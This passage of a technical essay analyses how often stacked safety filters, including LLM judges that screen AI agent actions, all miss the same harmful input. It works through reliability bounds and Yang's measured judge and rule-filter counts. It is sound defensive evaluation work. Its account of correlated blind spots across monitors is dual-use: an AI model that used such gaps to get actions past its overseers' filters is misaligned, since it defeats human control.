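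Another check is to sort the prompts by difficulty and see whether the correlation disappears among prompts of similar difficulty. Yang tried this with language-model judges. For each pair of judges, Yang scored the difficulty of each action from the verdicts of the other layers. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' correlation, depending on the score used and on whether a referral to a human counted as a miss. Yang concludes that the data don't determine how much of the correlation is due to difficulty.

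Grouping prompts by a difficulty score does not fully separate shared difficulty from other causes of correlated misses. A rough score leaves some variation in difficulty within each group, so part of the correlation between two filters' misses remains even if shared difficulty is its only cause. If the score is based on other filters' misses, it also reflects any weakness those filters share with the pair, and the effect of that weakness is counted as difficulty.

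In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ describes a pool of possible programs rather than a particular filter, and E[θⁿ] is the average for systems whose members are drawn from that pool at random. A particular pattern matcher gives the same verdict every time, so its chance of missing a given prompt is either 0 or 1. Two particular programs can by chance fail on entirely different inputs, even if difficulty is constant across the pool. Littlewood and colleagues say that such averages can guide design decisions but don't support strong claims about one particular system. For a buyer with five specific products, the bounds are therefore a reasonable expectation if the products resemble random draws from a common pool, but not a guarantee.

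### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

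Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of cases.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, although independence predicts fewer than one. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

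Programs written at different universities also failed on the same cases, so shared teaching does not explain the overlap. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine both failed on 325 cases, compared with about two expected under independence. Some programmers had made the same conceptual mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong at limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

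The counts provide a rough check of the difficulty model, with the 27 programs as the pool. Per million cases, the average program fails 702 times, the average pair fails together about 13 times, and the average group of three fails together 1.1 times. Given the single and pairwise averages, the model allows a range of 0.24 to 12.5 for groups of three, while independence would give about 0.0003. The observed 1.1 is within the model's range, but the range is so wide that this is only mild support.

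Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one application they studied, and most of their programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Redundancy still helped in their experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems that took a majority vote among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some did worse than some single programs.

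### Filters that find different prompts hard

The students all used the same programming language and had no prescribed method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so for filters A and B

both miss = *p*A *p*B + covariance of θA and θB

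The covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all harmful prompts are in plain language and half are in code. Filter A misses 4% of the plain prompts and 16% of the coded ones, while filter B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If they err independently on each prompt, 0.64% of prompts slip past both, which is less than the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. With two filters like A, 1.36% would slip past both.

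Mixing types therefore helps here. In general, the overlap of an A and a B can't exceed the average of the overlap of two A's and the overlap of two B's. Littlewood and Miller prove that, other things being equal, a system that fails only if all its members fail does best when it uses every available method as evenly as possible. With three methods and five programs, two A's, two B's and a C are better than three A's, a B and a C. But other things often aren't equal. If B is much weaker than A, two A's can be better than one of each, because the benefit of B failing on different prompts may not make up for it failing on more of them.

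If the covariance were known to be negative, the independence product would be a safe upper limit for a pair, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a contrived case. In Knight and Leveson's data, the correlation was positive.

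Allowing the filters to differ also removes the bounds. Any stack, including the blind-spot stack, fits the extended model, because one can set each filter's difficulty to 1 on the prompts it misses and 0 on the others. Zero correlation between pairs therefore no longer implies mutual independence, and the range for the joint miss rate is again the one from the linear program.

Part of the result holds under a weaker assumption, in which the filters differ in strength but agree on which prompts are harder, so that θ rises for all of them together. They must still err independently on each prompt. Their misses are then associated, so the independence product is a valid lower bound, and zero correlation in every pair again implies mutual independence. An evaluator can check whether the filters agree on difficulty by comparing their miss rates across types of prompt. If one filter does worse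 on coded prompts and another on plain ones, as A and B do, the assumption fails.

### A cause that disables every filter

Some joint failures have an identifiable source. Five filters may all rely on the same component to decode a prompt, for example, and all miss whatever that component garbles. Eslamimehr represents this with an event B that has a probability of at most γ. Outside B, the filters' misses are mutually independent. Inside B, anything can happen. The worst case is that every filter misses whenever B occurs, so

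joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the filters' miss rates outside B)

If γ is 0.1% and each of five filters misses 10% of prompts outside B, the bound is 0.101%. Doubling the number of filters only lowers it to about 0.1%. Neither more filters nor better ones can bring the bound below γ. An evaluator who wants to certify a joint miss rate of 0.01% from these assumptions first has to show that γ is no more than 0.01%. The true rate may be lower than γ, since an added filter might catch some prompts during B, but the assumptions don't guarantee this. Eslamimehr uses the result to argue for filters that differ in vendor, training data and type of input.

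The bound is most useful when the common cause B is rare and the filters behave independently otherwise. If B covers all the hard prompts in the easy-and-hard example, γ is 5% and the bound is just over 5%, which is valid but weaker than the 3.44% ceiling given by the overlap of any pair of filters.

Eslamimehr wants developers to estimate γ from exercises in which testers attack the system or the incoming data change. A team could list what its filters share, such as a base model, a text decoder or a policy document, and try to make each shared part fail. If B disables every filter, every pair of filters misses all the prompts in B, so γ can't exceed the smallest pairwise overlap measured on the same population. This check covers only causes that the test set contains, so it would not reveal an outage that makes every filter time out and lets all prompts through.

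The bound can therefore fail if there is a cause that nobody has listed, or if the filters remain correlated outside B, perhaps because of ordinary differences in difficulty. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. It also finds the subjective arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom. The same difficulty arises for filters if the product outside B is something like 0.001%.

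### The beta factor

Engineers who assess hardware often can't estimate each common cause separately, so they use one number for all of them. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced this beta factor in 1975, and it may be the most common approach across industries. β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that such a cause takes out every component, and that the remaining failures are independent. For *n* filters with the same miss rate *p*, this gives approximately

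joint miss rate ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 10% and β at 5%, five filters let through about 0.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.001% under independence. Nearly all of the 0.5% comes from β*p*, which doesn't depend on the number of filters. β*p* plays the same role as γ, but engineers can set β from general experience without identifying the causes.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, derives β from 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The resulting values range from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the response. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that the scores seem arbitrary and that fixing one or two problems doesn't change β.

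Those values would be a poor default for filters. Yang found that two language-model judges missed the same 5.2% of harmful actions, which corresponds to a β of about 46%.

With pairwise data, an evaluator can estimate β instead of taking it from elsewhere. For alike filters, the beta-factor model describes the stack that reaches the difficulty model's ceiling, in which some prompts defeat every filter and all the others are equally difficult. In the easy-and-hard example, fitting the beta-factor model to the single and pairwise rates gives a β of about 36% and a joint miss rate of 3.11% for both five and ten filters. The true rates are 1.64% for five and 0.54% for ten.

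The overestimate arises because hard prompts in the example don't defeat every filter every time. The binomial failure rate model, another tool from the nuclear industry, allows for this by giving each component a chance of surviving a shared shock. Kelly and Hemphill compared several such methods on simulated data and found the beta factor conservative. The binomial estimates were best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, but could be too low when the failures didn't follow the binomial pattern. For a safety claim, an estimate that is too high is usually better than one that is too low. Testing three or more filters together would show how far off the estimate is.

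The beta factor can also give impossible results when filters have unequal miss rates. Engineers sometimes replace the separate failure rates with their geometric mean, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this may be unrealistic unless the rates are similar. For two filters that miss 1% and 64% of harmful prompts, the geometric mean is 8%. A β of 20% then implies that at least 1.6% of harmful prompts slip past both filters, which is impossible because the better filter misses only 1%.

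## The bounds tested on five measured filters

Yang ran five filters on the same harmful cases and published how many got past each filter, each pair and several larger groups. We can therefore test the bounds by calculating them from the single and pairwise counts alone and comparing them with the counts for the larger groups.

The cases are actions an AI agent proposes, such as shell commands, file deletions and network requests. The arithmetic is the same as for prompts.

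### The filters and the actions

One filter is the layer of 174 pattern-matching rules in the safety program that Yang introduced in *AgentTrust* (2026). The other four are language-model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Every filter returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review.

The test uses 560 actions labelled as ones to block, from three collections:

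- 129 come from AgentTrust's own benchmark, which its developer used to tune the rules.
- 344 come from the larger collection that the project wrote later and used to patch the rules.
- 87 come from a set about cloud services, databases, software supply chains and similar areas. A language model helped to write these cases, and a human then relabelled them without seeing the original labels. Cases on which the two labels disagreed were left out.

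All the rates below describe this mixture of cases, and nobody rewrote the actions to get past the filters.

"Allow" and "warn" both let the action run, so both count as misses. A "review" verdict holds the action and refers it to a person or another policy. Yang's strict scoring counts a review as a miss, and the lenient scoring counts it as a catch.

| Filter | Misses, strict | Of which reviews | Misses, lenient |
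| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 78 | 3 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 47 | 8 |
| Haiku | 76 | 17 | 59 |
| Opus | 61 | 2 | 59 |
| Sonnet | 107 | 12 | 95 |

For each of the three Claude judges, the strict miss count is the lenient miss count plus the number of reviews. Nobody recorded which version of GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts or what settings it used. An older version of Opus than the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches.

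### What an evaluator with pairwise data would see

The next table gives the pairwise counts under the strict scoring. The expected counts, the correlations and all the bounds that follow are new calculations from Yang's counts and do not come from the paper's tables.

| Pair | Both miss | Expected if independent | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, Sonnet | 53 | 11.7 | 0.60 |
| Haiku, Sonnet | 52 | 14.5 | 0.50 |
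| Haiku, Opus | 35 | 8.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5, Haiku | 31 | 7.5 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5, Opus | 27 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5, Sonnet | 32 | 10.5 | 0.33 |
| Rules, Haiku | 14 | 10.6 | 0.05 |
| Rules, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 7.7 | 0.04 |
| Rules, Sonnet | 14 | 14.9 | −0.01 |
| Rules, Opus | 7 | 8.5 | −0.02 |

The number of actions that any two judges both miss is about three to five times what it would be if their misses were independent, but the number that the rules and a judge both miss is roughly what independence would give.

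For four stacks, the number of actions that got past every filter is either published directly or can be found by subtracting published figures. The table compares these counts with the bounds, both out of 560 actions. The sharp range comes from the linear program.

| Stack | Independence product | Bonferroni ceiling | Dawson–Sankoff ceiling | Sharp range | Actual count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
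| Haiku, Opus, Sonnet | 1.6 | 456 | 46.7 | 27 to 35 | 32 |
| The same three and GPT-5.5 | 0.16 | 1,312 | 38.3 | 0 to 27 | 19 |
| The same three and the rules | 0.22 | 1,211 | 29.2 | 0 to 7 | 4 |
| All five | 0.02 | 2,504 | 27.5 | 0 to 7 | 2 |

The independence product is too low for every stack, by a factor of about 20 for the three Claude judges, about 120 for four judges and about 90 for all five filters. The Bonferroni ceiling is valid but too loose to be useful. For three of the stacks it exceeds the number of actions in the test, and for the Claude judges it is 456 actions, although Opus alone lets through only 61.

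In all four stacks, the sharp ceiling equals the smallest pairwise overlap, so finding it doesn't require a linear program. The Dawson–Sankoff bound gives only the average overlap, which is almost four times the sharp ceiling for the full stack.

### Why the three Claude judges leave so little room

Opus misses 61 actions. Of those, Sonnet catches 8 and misses 53, while Haiku misses 35. Sonnet catches at most 8 of the 35 that Haiku misses, so between 27 and 35 actions get past all three judges.

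An evaluator could therefore prove from pairwise data alone that at least 4.8% of the harmful actions get past all three judges. Multiplying the judges' individual miss rates, which assumes independence, would have given an estimate of 0.3%.

Adding GPT-5.5 lowers the ceiling only from 35 to 27, but it removes the floor entirely. GPT-5.5 catches 34 of the actions that Opus misses, which is enough to include every action that gets past the three Claude judges. The same single and pairwise counts would result if no action got past all four judges and these numbers got past exactly three:

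- 31 past Haiku, Opus and Sonnet
- 20 past GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet
- 12 past GPT-5.5, Haiku and Sonnet
- 3 past GPT-5.5, Haiku and Opus

Another 32 actions would get past exactly two judges and 37 past exactly one. In fact, 19 actions got past all four. The additional fact that 32 actions got past the Claude judges would not raise the lower bound above zero or reduce the upper bound below 27.

Adding the rules changes the bounds more. The rules miss only 7 of the actions that Opus misses, so at most 7 can get past any stack that contains both. This range of 0 to 7 is slightly narrower than the Claude range of 27 to 35 in absolute terms, but much wider in relative terms. The top of the Claude range is only 1.3 times the bottom, while a range that starts at zero has no such limit. The evaluator knows that the full stack lets through at most 1.25% of these actions, but not whether it lets through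 any.

The difficulty model does give a lower bound for the judges. It puts the number of prompts that all four judges miss between 10 and 35, if they are treated as alike, with their average miss rate and average overlap. The smallest overlap lowers the upper bound to 27, and the actual count of 19 falls within the range. This is only a rough check, because the judges' miss counts range from 55 to 107. The model is a poor choice for all five filters, because the judges are strongly correlated with each other but almost uncorrelated with the rules, which couldn't happen if the filters were alike.

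### Choosing a filter to add

For a deployer who already runs the three Claude judges, the rules are a better fourth filter than GPT-5.5. Adding the rules cuts the number of actions that get through from 32 to 4, while adding GPT-5.5 cuts it to 19. A deployer comparing solo miss rates might still choose GPT-5.5, because it misses 55 actions and the rules miss 78. The pairwise ceilings, 7 with the rules and 27 with GPT-5.5, put the two filters in the right order here, but they couldn't guarantee it because both ranges start at zero.

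Yang also tests this point on the four possible stacks of three judges. Under the strict scoring, the rules catch between 17 and 28 of the actions that each stack lets through, while a fourth judge catches between 0 and 13.

Adding a pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rule filter's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the harmful actions that any of these three-judge stacks had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which misses 85.7% of the harmful actions, caught two or three of each stack's misses.

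### Near-zero correlation is not established independence

Yang reports a median correlation of 0.43 across the six pairs of judges, and all six correlations are significant. The median is 0.014 across the four pairs that combine the rules with a judge, and none of those correlations is significant.

Yang also expresses each stack as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many independent filters, each with the geometric mean of the stack's miss rates, would let through the same share of harmful prompts. Under the strict scoring, any two judges are equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules with one judge are equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges are equivalent to 1.65, less than the rules with one judge, and the full stack of five is equivalent to 2.77. The measure describes independence rather than safety, so a stack of poor filters that fail independently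 scores well even though it lets many harmful prompts through.

Because small correlations can still matter, Yang also tried to show that the rules and the judges *are* independent. The test uses the odds ratio, which compares the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge misses it with the odds when the judge catches it. Independence gives an odds ratio of 1. Yang decided in advance to accept a pair as close enough to independent if its odds ratio was reliably between 0.5 and 2. (Yang had already seen odds ratios from an earlier set of verdicts, but fixed the limits before collecting new ones.)

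None of the four pairs passed, mainly because so few actions get past both filters that the estimates are imprecise. The rules and Sonnet came closest, with an interval of 0.51 to 1.59 under the strict scoring, but they did not pass after the correction for testing four pairs.

All four pairs passed an easier test, which required only a correlation below 0.30. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it under the lenient scoring, even though their odds ratio was 8.5, so passing this test isn't evidence of independence. Yang concludes that the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but did not establish independence.

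The rules miss 13.9% of all the harmful actions and a similar share of those that get past several judges. They miss 4 of the 32 that get past the three Claude judges (12.5%) and 2 of the 19 that get past all four judges (10.5%). Multiplying the judges' joint miss rate by the rules' miss rate would therefore have predicted 2.6 misses for the full stack, close to the actual 2. This is a much better estimate than the 0.02 from multiplying all five rates, because it assumes independence only where the data show no sign of correlation. But it requires a count of what gets past all four judges, which an evaluator with pairwise data doesn't have. It also assumes that the rules are independent of the judges as a group, which near-zero correlations with each judge separately don't prove.

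### How the scoring of reviews changes the results

GPT-5.5 flags 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, far more than any other filter. Its miss rate is 1.4%, by far the lowest of the five, if reviews count as catches, but an unremarkable 9.8% if they count as misses.

Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the scoring:

| Conclusion | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
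| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.5's correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions that GPT-5.5 catches after the three Claude judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge, against 1.2 to 1.3 for two Claude judges | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

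Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are changes in size rather than direction. In each case the lenient scoring favours the filter that defers most often. GPT-5.5 appears to catch 21 actions that the Claude judges miss. It blocks 13 of these and refers the other 8 for review, though there may be no reviewer.

The bounds hold under the lenient scoring too, but the numbers are very different:

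| Stack | Independence product | Sharp range | Actual count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku, Opus, Sonnet | 1.1 | 19 to 29 | 26 |
| The same three and GPT-5.5 | 0.015 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| The same three and the rules | 0.14 | 0 to 7 | 4 |
| All five | 0.002 | 0 to 2 | 2 |

Two of the actual counts equal the ceiling. Every action that got past both GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also got past Haiku and Opus, and the two actions that got past both GPT-5.5 and the rules also got past the other three filters. A real stack can therefore miss as many actions as the smallest overlap allows, so that figure isn't necessarily pessimistic, although the counts here are small.

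Under the strict scoring, 19 actions get past all four judges, compared with 5 under the lenient scoring. No judge blocked the other 14, but at least one asked for a review of each, so the outcome would depend on whether a person did the review and got it right. Two actions get past all five filters under either scoring, so these must be the same two actions, and no filter referred them to a person.

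### Mixing counts from different runs

Updating only a judge's miss count when a vendor releases a new version can produce inconsistent figures. When Yang repeated the test with every model version fixed, using an earlier version of Sonnet, the number of actions that Sonnet missed under the strict scoring fell from 107 to 31. Combining that 31 with the original overlap of 53 between Opus and Sonnet would imply that Sonnet shared 53 misses with Opus but had only 31 in total, which is impossible.

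The version explains most but not all of the change. An older set of verdicts, listed in Yang's records under that same earlier version, has 38 misses under the lenient scoring, compared with 21 in the repeat. The collection conditions also differed. False alarms on the 379 harmless actions rose from 6 to 76.

The pattern of correlations was much more stable than the individual miss rates. In the repeat, two judges again counted as only 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, while the rules combined with one judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18. A developer can therefore probably use older data to choose which kinds of filter to combine, but not to calculate a bound for the current versions.

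### Do judges from different companies fail separately?

Three of the four judges are Claude models, so their shared vendor might explain much of the overlap. GPT-5.5 is somewhat less correlated with them than they are with each other, but its verdicts were collected differently, and Yang does not treat the gap as evidence that mixing vendors helps.

Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recorded the model version on every call, and tested the judge on 431 of the harmful actions. Under the strict scoring, its correlations with the other four judges were between 0.40 and 0.50, about the same as the correlation between two Claude judges. Its correlation with the rules was 0.06.

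Studies of language models on other tasks also find that models from different companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture.

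This measure doesn't convert directly into a miss overlap. It covers only questions that both models got wrong and tracks whether they gave the same wrong answer. A filter can be wrong about a harmful action only by failing to stop it, so two filters that both miss always give the same wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to what an evaluator needs. It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given their accuracy. When there are only two possible answers and the models' probabilities aren't used, the measure depends only on whether the models are right or wrong on the same questions. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.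 Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

If the trend extends to filters, replacing every filter in a stack with a better one would lower each miss rate but make the remaining misses overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a result that fits this. Recent GPT, Claude and Grok models were asked to choose the better of two responses. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.20 among the five weaker open-weight judges that made the same kind of comparison, and only 0.07 between a leading model and one of these weaker ones.

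On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges were right only 71% of the time, with an average correlation of 0.60. By the three-filter floor formula, these averages imply that all three were wrong on at least about 12% of the comparisons. If their errors were independent, the share would be about 2%. The errors go in both directions, so these figures aren't miss rates for a filter.

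Multiplying error rates also underestimates shared errors in larger panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independence predicts fewer than one. The study's average error rate and correlation imply a Dawson–Sankoff upper bound of about 177 questions, so the bound again holds but is more than three times the observed count.

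A developer could try to narrow such a range by fitting a statistical model to the pairwise data. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) did this for 67 language models on a set of mathematics problems. The statistical model gives each language model a hidden score on each problem and counts a low score as a wrong answer. It sets the correlations between scores to match how often each pair of language models was wrong together. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, but they failed on 5.2%, or 17 of 330. Chen attributes the difference to problems that defeat every language model at once, which pairwise correlations cannot represent. For a filter stack, this kind of estimate would be too low when the filters share a blind spot.

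## Sample size and direct tests of the whole stack

The bounds hold for true rates, the rates an evaluator would find by testing every harmful prompt. Testing a sample gives only estimates of them. In Yang's test of 560 harmful actions, the rules and Opus both missed 7, or 1.25%, but another 560 actions of the same kind could easily have produced 4 or 10 misses.

An upper confidence limit allows for this. The exact binomial method sets the limit at the true rate for which a count as low as the observed one would occur in only 5% of tests. For 7 in 560, the limit is about 2.3%. Unless stated otherwise, all limits here are one-sided 95% limits. They assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the population, which may differ from the prompts seen in deployment.

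### The smallest estimate tends to be too low

The smallest overlap needs extra care because the evaluator picks it after seeing the data. In the blind-spot stack, five filters all miss the same 1% of harmful prompts, and every pair has an overlap of 1%. Suppose a buyer has ten reports, one for each pair, each based on its own 1,000 prompts. Each report will show 10 shared misses on average, but the smallest of the ten counts will average only about 5.5. A buyer who takes the smallest measured overlap as the ceiling would typically put the joint miss rate at no more than about 0.55%, when the true rate is 1%.

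Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, study this problem in econometrics, where researchers often take the lowest of several estimated upper bounds. They note that the resulting bounds tend to be much tighter than the true ones, and they correct for this by adding an allowance for sampling error to each bound before choosing the lowest.

Sample size can change which pair the evaluator chooses. Suppose one pair of filters has no shared misses in 100 prompts and another has 50 in 5,000. The estimates are 0% and 1%, but the 99.5% upper confidence limits are 5.2% and 1.4%, so the larger test gives the better bound. Choosing the lowest estimate and adding only its own margin of error would not be enough. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) points out that such a margin ignores the uncertainty in the bounds that were not chosen.

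### The Bonferroni correction

The buyer with ten reports could calculate a 95% limit for each pair and use the lowest. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being below the true overlap, so the chance that at least one of them is too low can exceed 5%. In the blind-spot example, at least one of the ten limits would be below 1% about a quarter of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of pairs. Each of the ten pairs gets a 99.5% limit, so the chance that at least one limit is too low is no more than 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. This holds however the estimates are related, and the buyer can choose any pair after seeing the results. In the example, the chance that at least one limit is too low falls below 3%.

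The correction and the Bonferroni bounds both use the fact that the chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The events are catches in the bounds on a filter stack and wrong confidence limits in the correction. Wrong limits are rare by design, so adding their chances works well, as it does for false alarms. The correction deals only with sampling error, so it can't fix the 460% ceiling in the running example, which would be just as bad if the rates were known exactly.

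Correcting for ten pairs raises the limit on the overlap between the rules and Opus in Yang's data from 2.3% to about 3%, but the joint miss rate doesn't need this correction. All five filters judged the same 560 actions, so the number that got past all of them can't exceed the smallest pair count, 7, whichever pair it came from. A direct count of joint misses would give a valid limit no higher than the one for 7, so 2.3% is already a valid ceiling. The 3% limit is needed for a claim about the chosen pair's own overlap, or if the ten overlaps come from separate samples.

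Bounds that combine several rates need limits on all of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) certifies systems made of several AI agents by calculating corrected lower and upper limits for every measured rate, then running a linear program over all the joint distributions that fit within those limits. Li proves that the spanning-tree bound remains valid even if the evaluator chooses the best tree after seeing the data, provided the limits for all pairs hold at once.

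### Counting joint misses

In Yang's data, a direct count finds two joint misses, which gives a lower limit than the smallest overlap does:

| What the evaluator counts | Count in 560 | Observed rate | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and Opus both miss, pair fixed in advance | 7 | 1.25% | 2.3% |
| Rules and Opus both miss, pair chosen from ten | 7 | 1.25% | 3.0% |
| All five filters miss | 2 | 0.36% | 1.1% |

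The direct count halves the ceiling, but it rests on only two joint misses. The corresponding lower limit is 0.06%, so the plausible rates span a factor of almost 20. Yang also resampled the 560 actions with replacement many times, and 13.7% of the resamples contained no joint miss.

More data would help the direct count much more than the pairwise bound. If the observed rates are the true ones, a test of 628 actions would produce about two joint misses, few enough to certify a joint miss rate below 1%. No amount of data on the smallest pairwise overlap could certify this, because the true rate of that overlap would be 1.25%.

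The direct count also takes fewer filter runs than testing pairs separately. Running all five filters on one prompt takes five runs and provides data on all ten pairs and the full stack, while running each pair on its own prompt takes 20 runs.

The count is valid only if the filters judged the same prompts. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm this from a table of verdicts, since its columns could come from unrelated tests. Their software therefore uses the weaker bound unless the user states that the whole system ran together.

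### Tests with no joint misses

If the true joint miss rate is *r*, the stack blocks all of *n* random prompts with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the limit for a test in which nothing gets through:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, uses this formula to give the number of clean trials needed for three common targets. The table adds the number needed if one prompt gets through, and the number needed for each pair if an evaluator tests ten pairs on separate prompts and relies on the best one:

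| Joint miss rate to certify | Direct test, no joint misses | Direct test, one joint miss | Each pair, no shared misses in the best pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 51 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,296 |

With five filters, the direct test for 0.1% takes 14,975 filter runs, compared with 105,920 for the ten pairwise tests. The pairwise tests also require a pair of filters that almost never miss the same prompt, which most stacks won't have.

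Finding no misses can be weak evidence if the test is small. None of the 129 actions from AgentTrust's own benchmark got past both the rules and any one of Yang's four judges. The upper confidence limit on the miss rate for 0 in 129 is 2.3%, the same as for 7 in 560.

A stack also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true joint miss rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, it will get through 2,995 prompts without a joint miss only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Certifying the 0.001% joint miss rate that independence predicts for the running example would take about 300,000 prompts with no joint misses.

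The evaluator has to choose the target and the number of prompts before the test. Suppose someone plans to test 299 prompts, continue to 473 if one gets through, and continue to 628 if two do. Passing at any one of these points would certify a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence if it were the only one planned. But a stack with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of the three points about 9% of the time, not 5%.

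Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a betting test that lets the evaluator check the results after every case and stop at any time. For a 1% target, one version starts with a score of 1, raises it by 0.5% whenever the stack blocks a prompt and cuts it by 49.5% whenever one gets through. The stack passes if the score reaches 20. If each new prompt has at least a 1% chance of getting through, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stack that blocks every prompt needs 601 prompts to pass instead of 299, and each prompt that gets through adds about 137 more.

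### Testing only what earlier filters missed

A direct test doesn't have to run every filter on every prompt. Once one filter has caught a prompt, that prompt can't be a joint miss, so the evaluator can set it aside. For example:

| Filter | Prompts it judges | Prompts it misses | Miss rate on those prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 3 | 250 | 100 | 40% |

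By the chain rule of probability, the joint miss rate is 10% × 25% × 40% = 1%. A full test of the same prompts would give exactly the same rate, and the calculation doesn't assume that the filters are independent. Running each filter only on the prompts that the earlier filters missed takes 11,250 filter runs instead of 30,000.

Multiplying the rates is valid because each rate describes the prompts that reach that filter. Li proves a similar result for guarantees on successive stages, and notes that ordinary guarantees don't meet this condition because they average over all inputs. A vendor's claim that its filter misses 10% of harmful prompts is an ordinary guarantee.

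The evaluator should calculate the confidence limit from the final count of prompts that all three filters missed. For 100 such prompts out of 10,000, the upper limit is about 1.2%. Multiplying Bonferroni-corrected limits for the three miss rates would give about 1.4%, because that method allows for error separately at each step.

If each filter's verdict depends only on the prompt, the order of the filters doesn't change the final count, but it does change how many judge calls are needed. In Yang's test, the pattern-matching rules miss 78 of the 560 actions, and Opus misses 7 of those. An evaluator who ran the rules first and Opus second would need 78 calls to Opus and at most 7 to each of the other three judges, for a total of at most 99. Running all four judges on everything would take 2,240 calls, and starting with a judge would take at least 560.

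The order of the filters can change the count if a filter rewrites the prompt, for example by removing a suspicious passage, or if a later filter sees the earlier verdicts. In either case, the evaluator has to use the same order as the deployed system. Assessing prompts in batches can also change the results. Yang had three judges assess about 100 actions in batches of ten and then one at a time, and between 6% and 10% of the catch-or-miss results changed.

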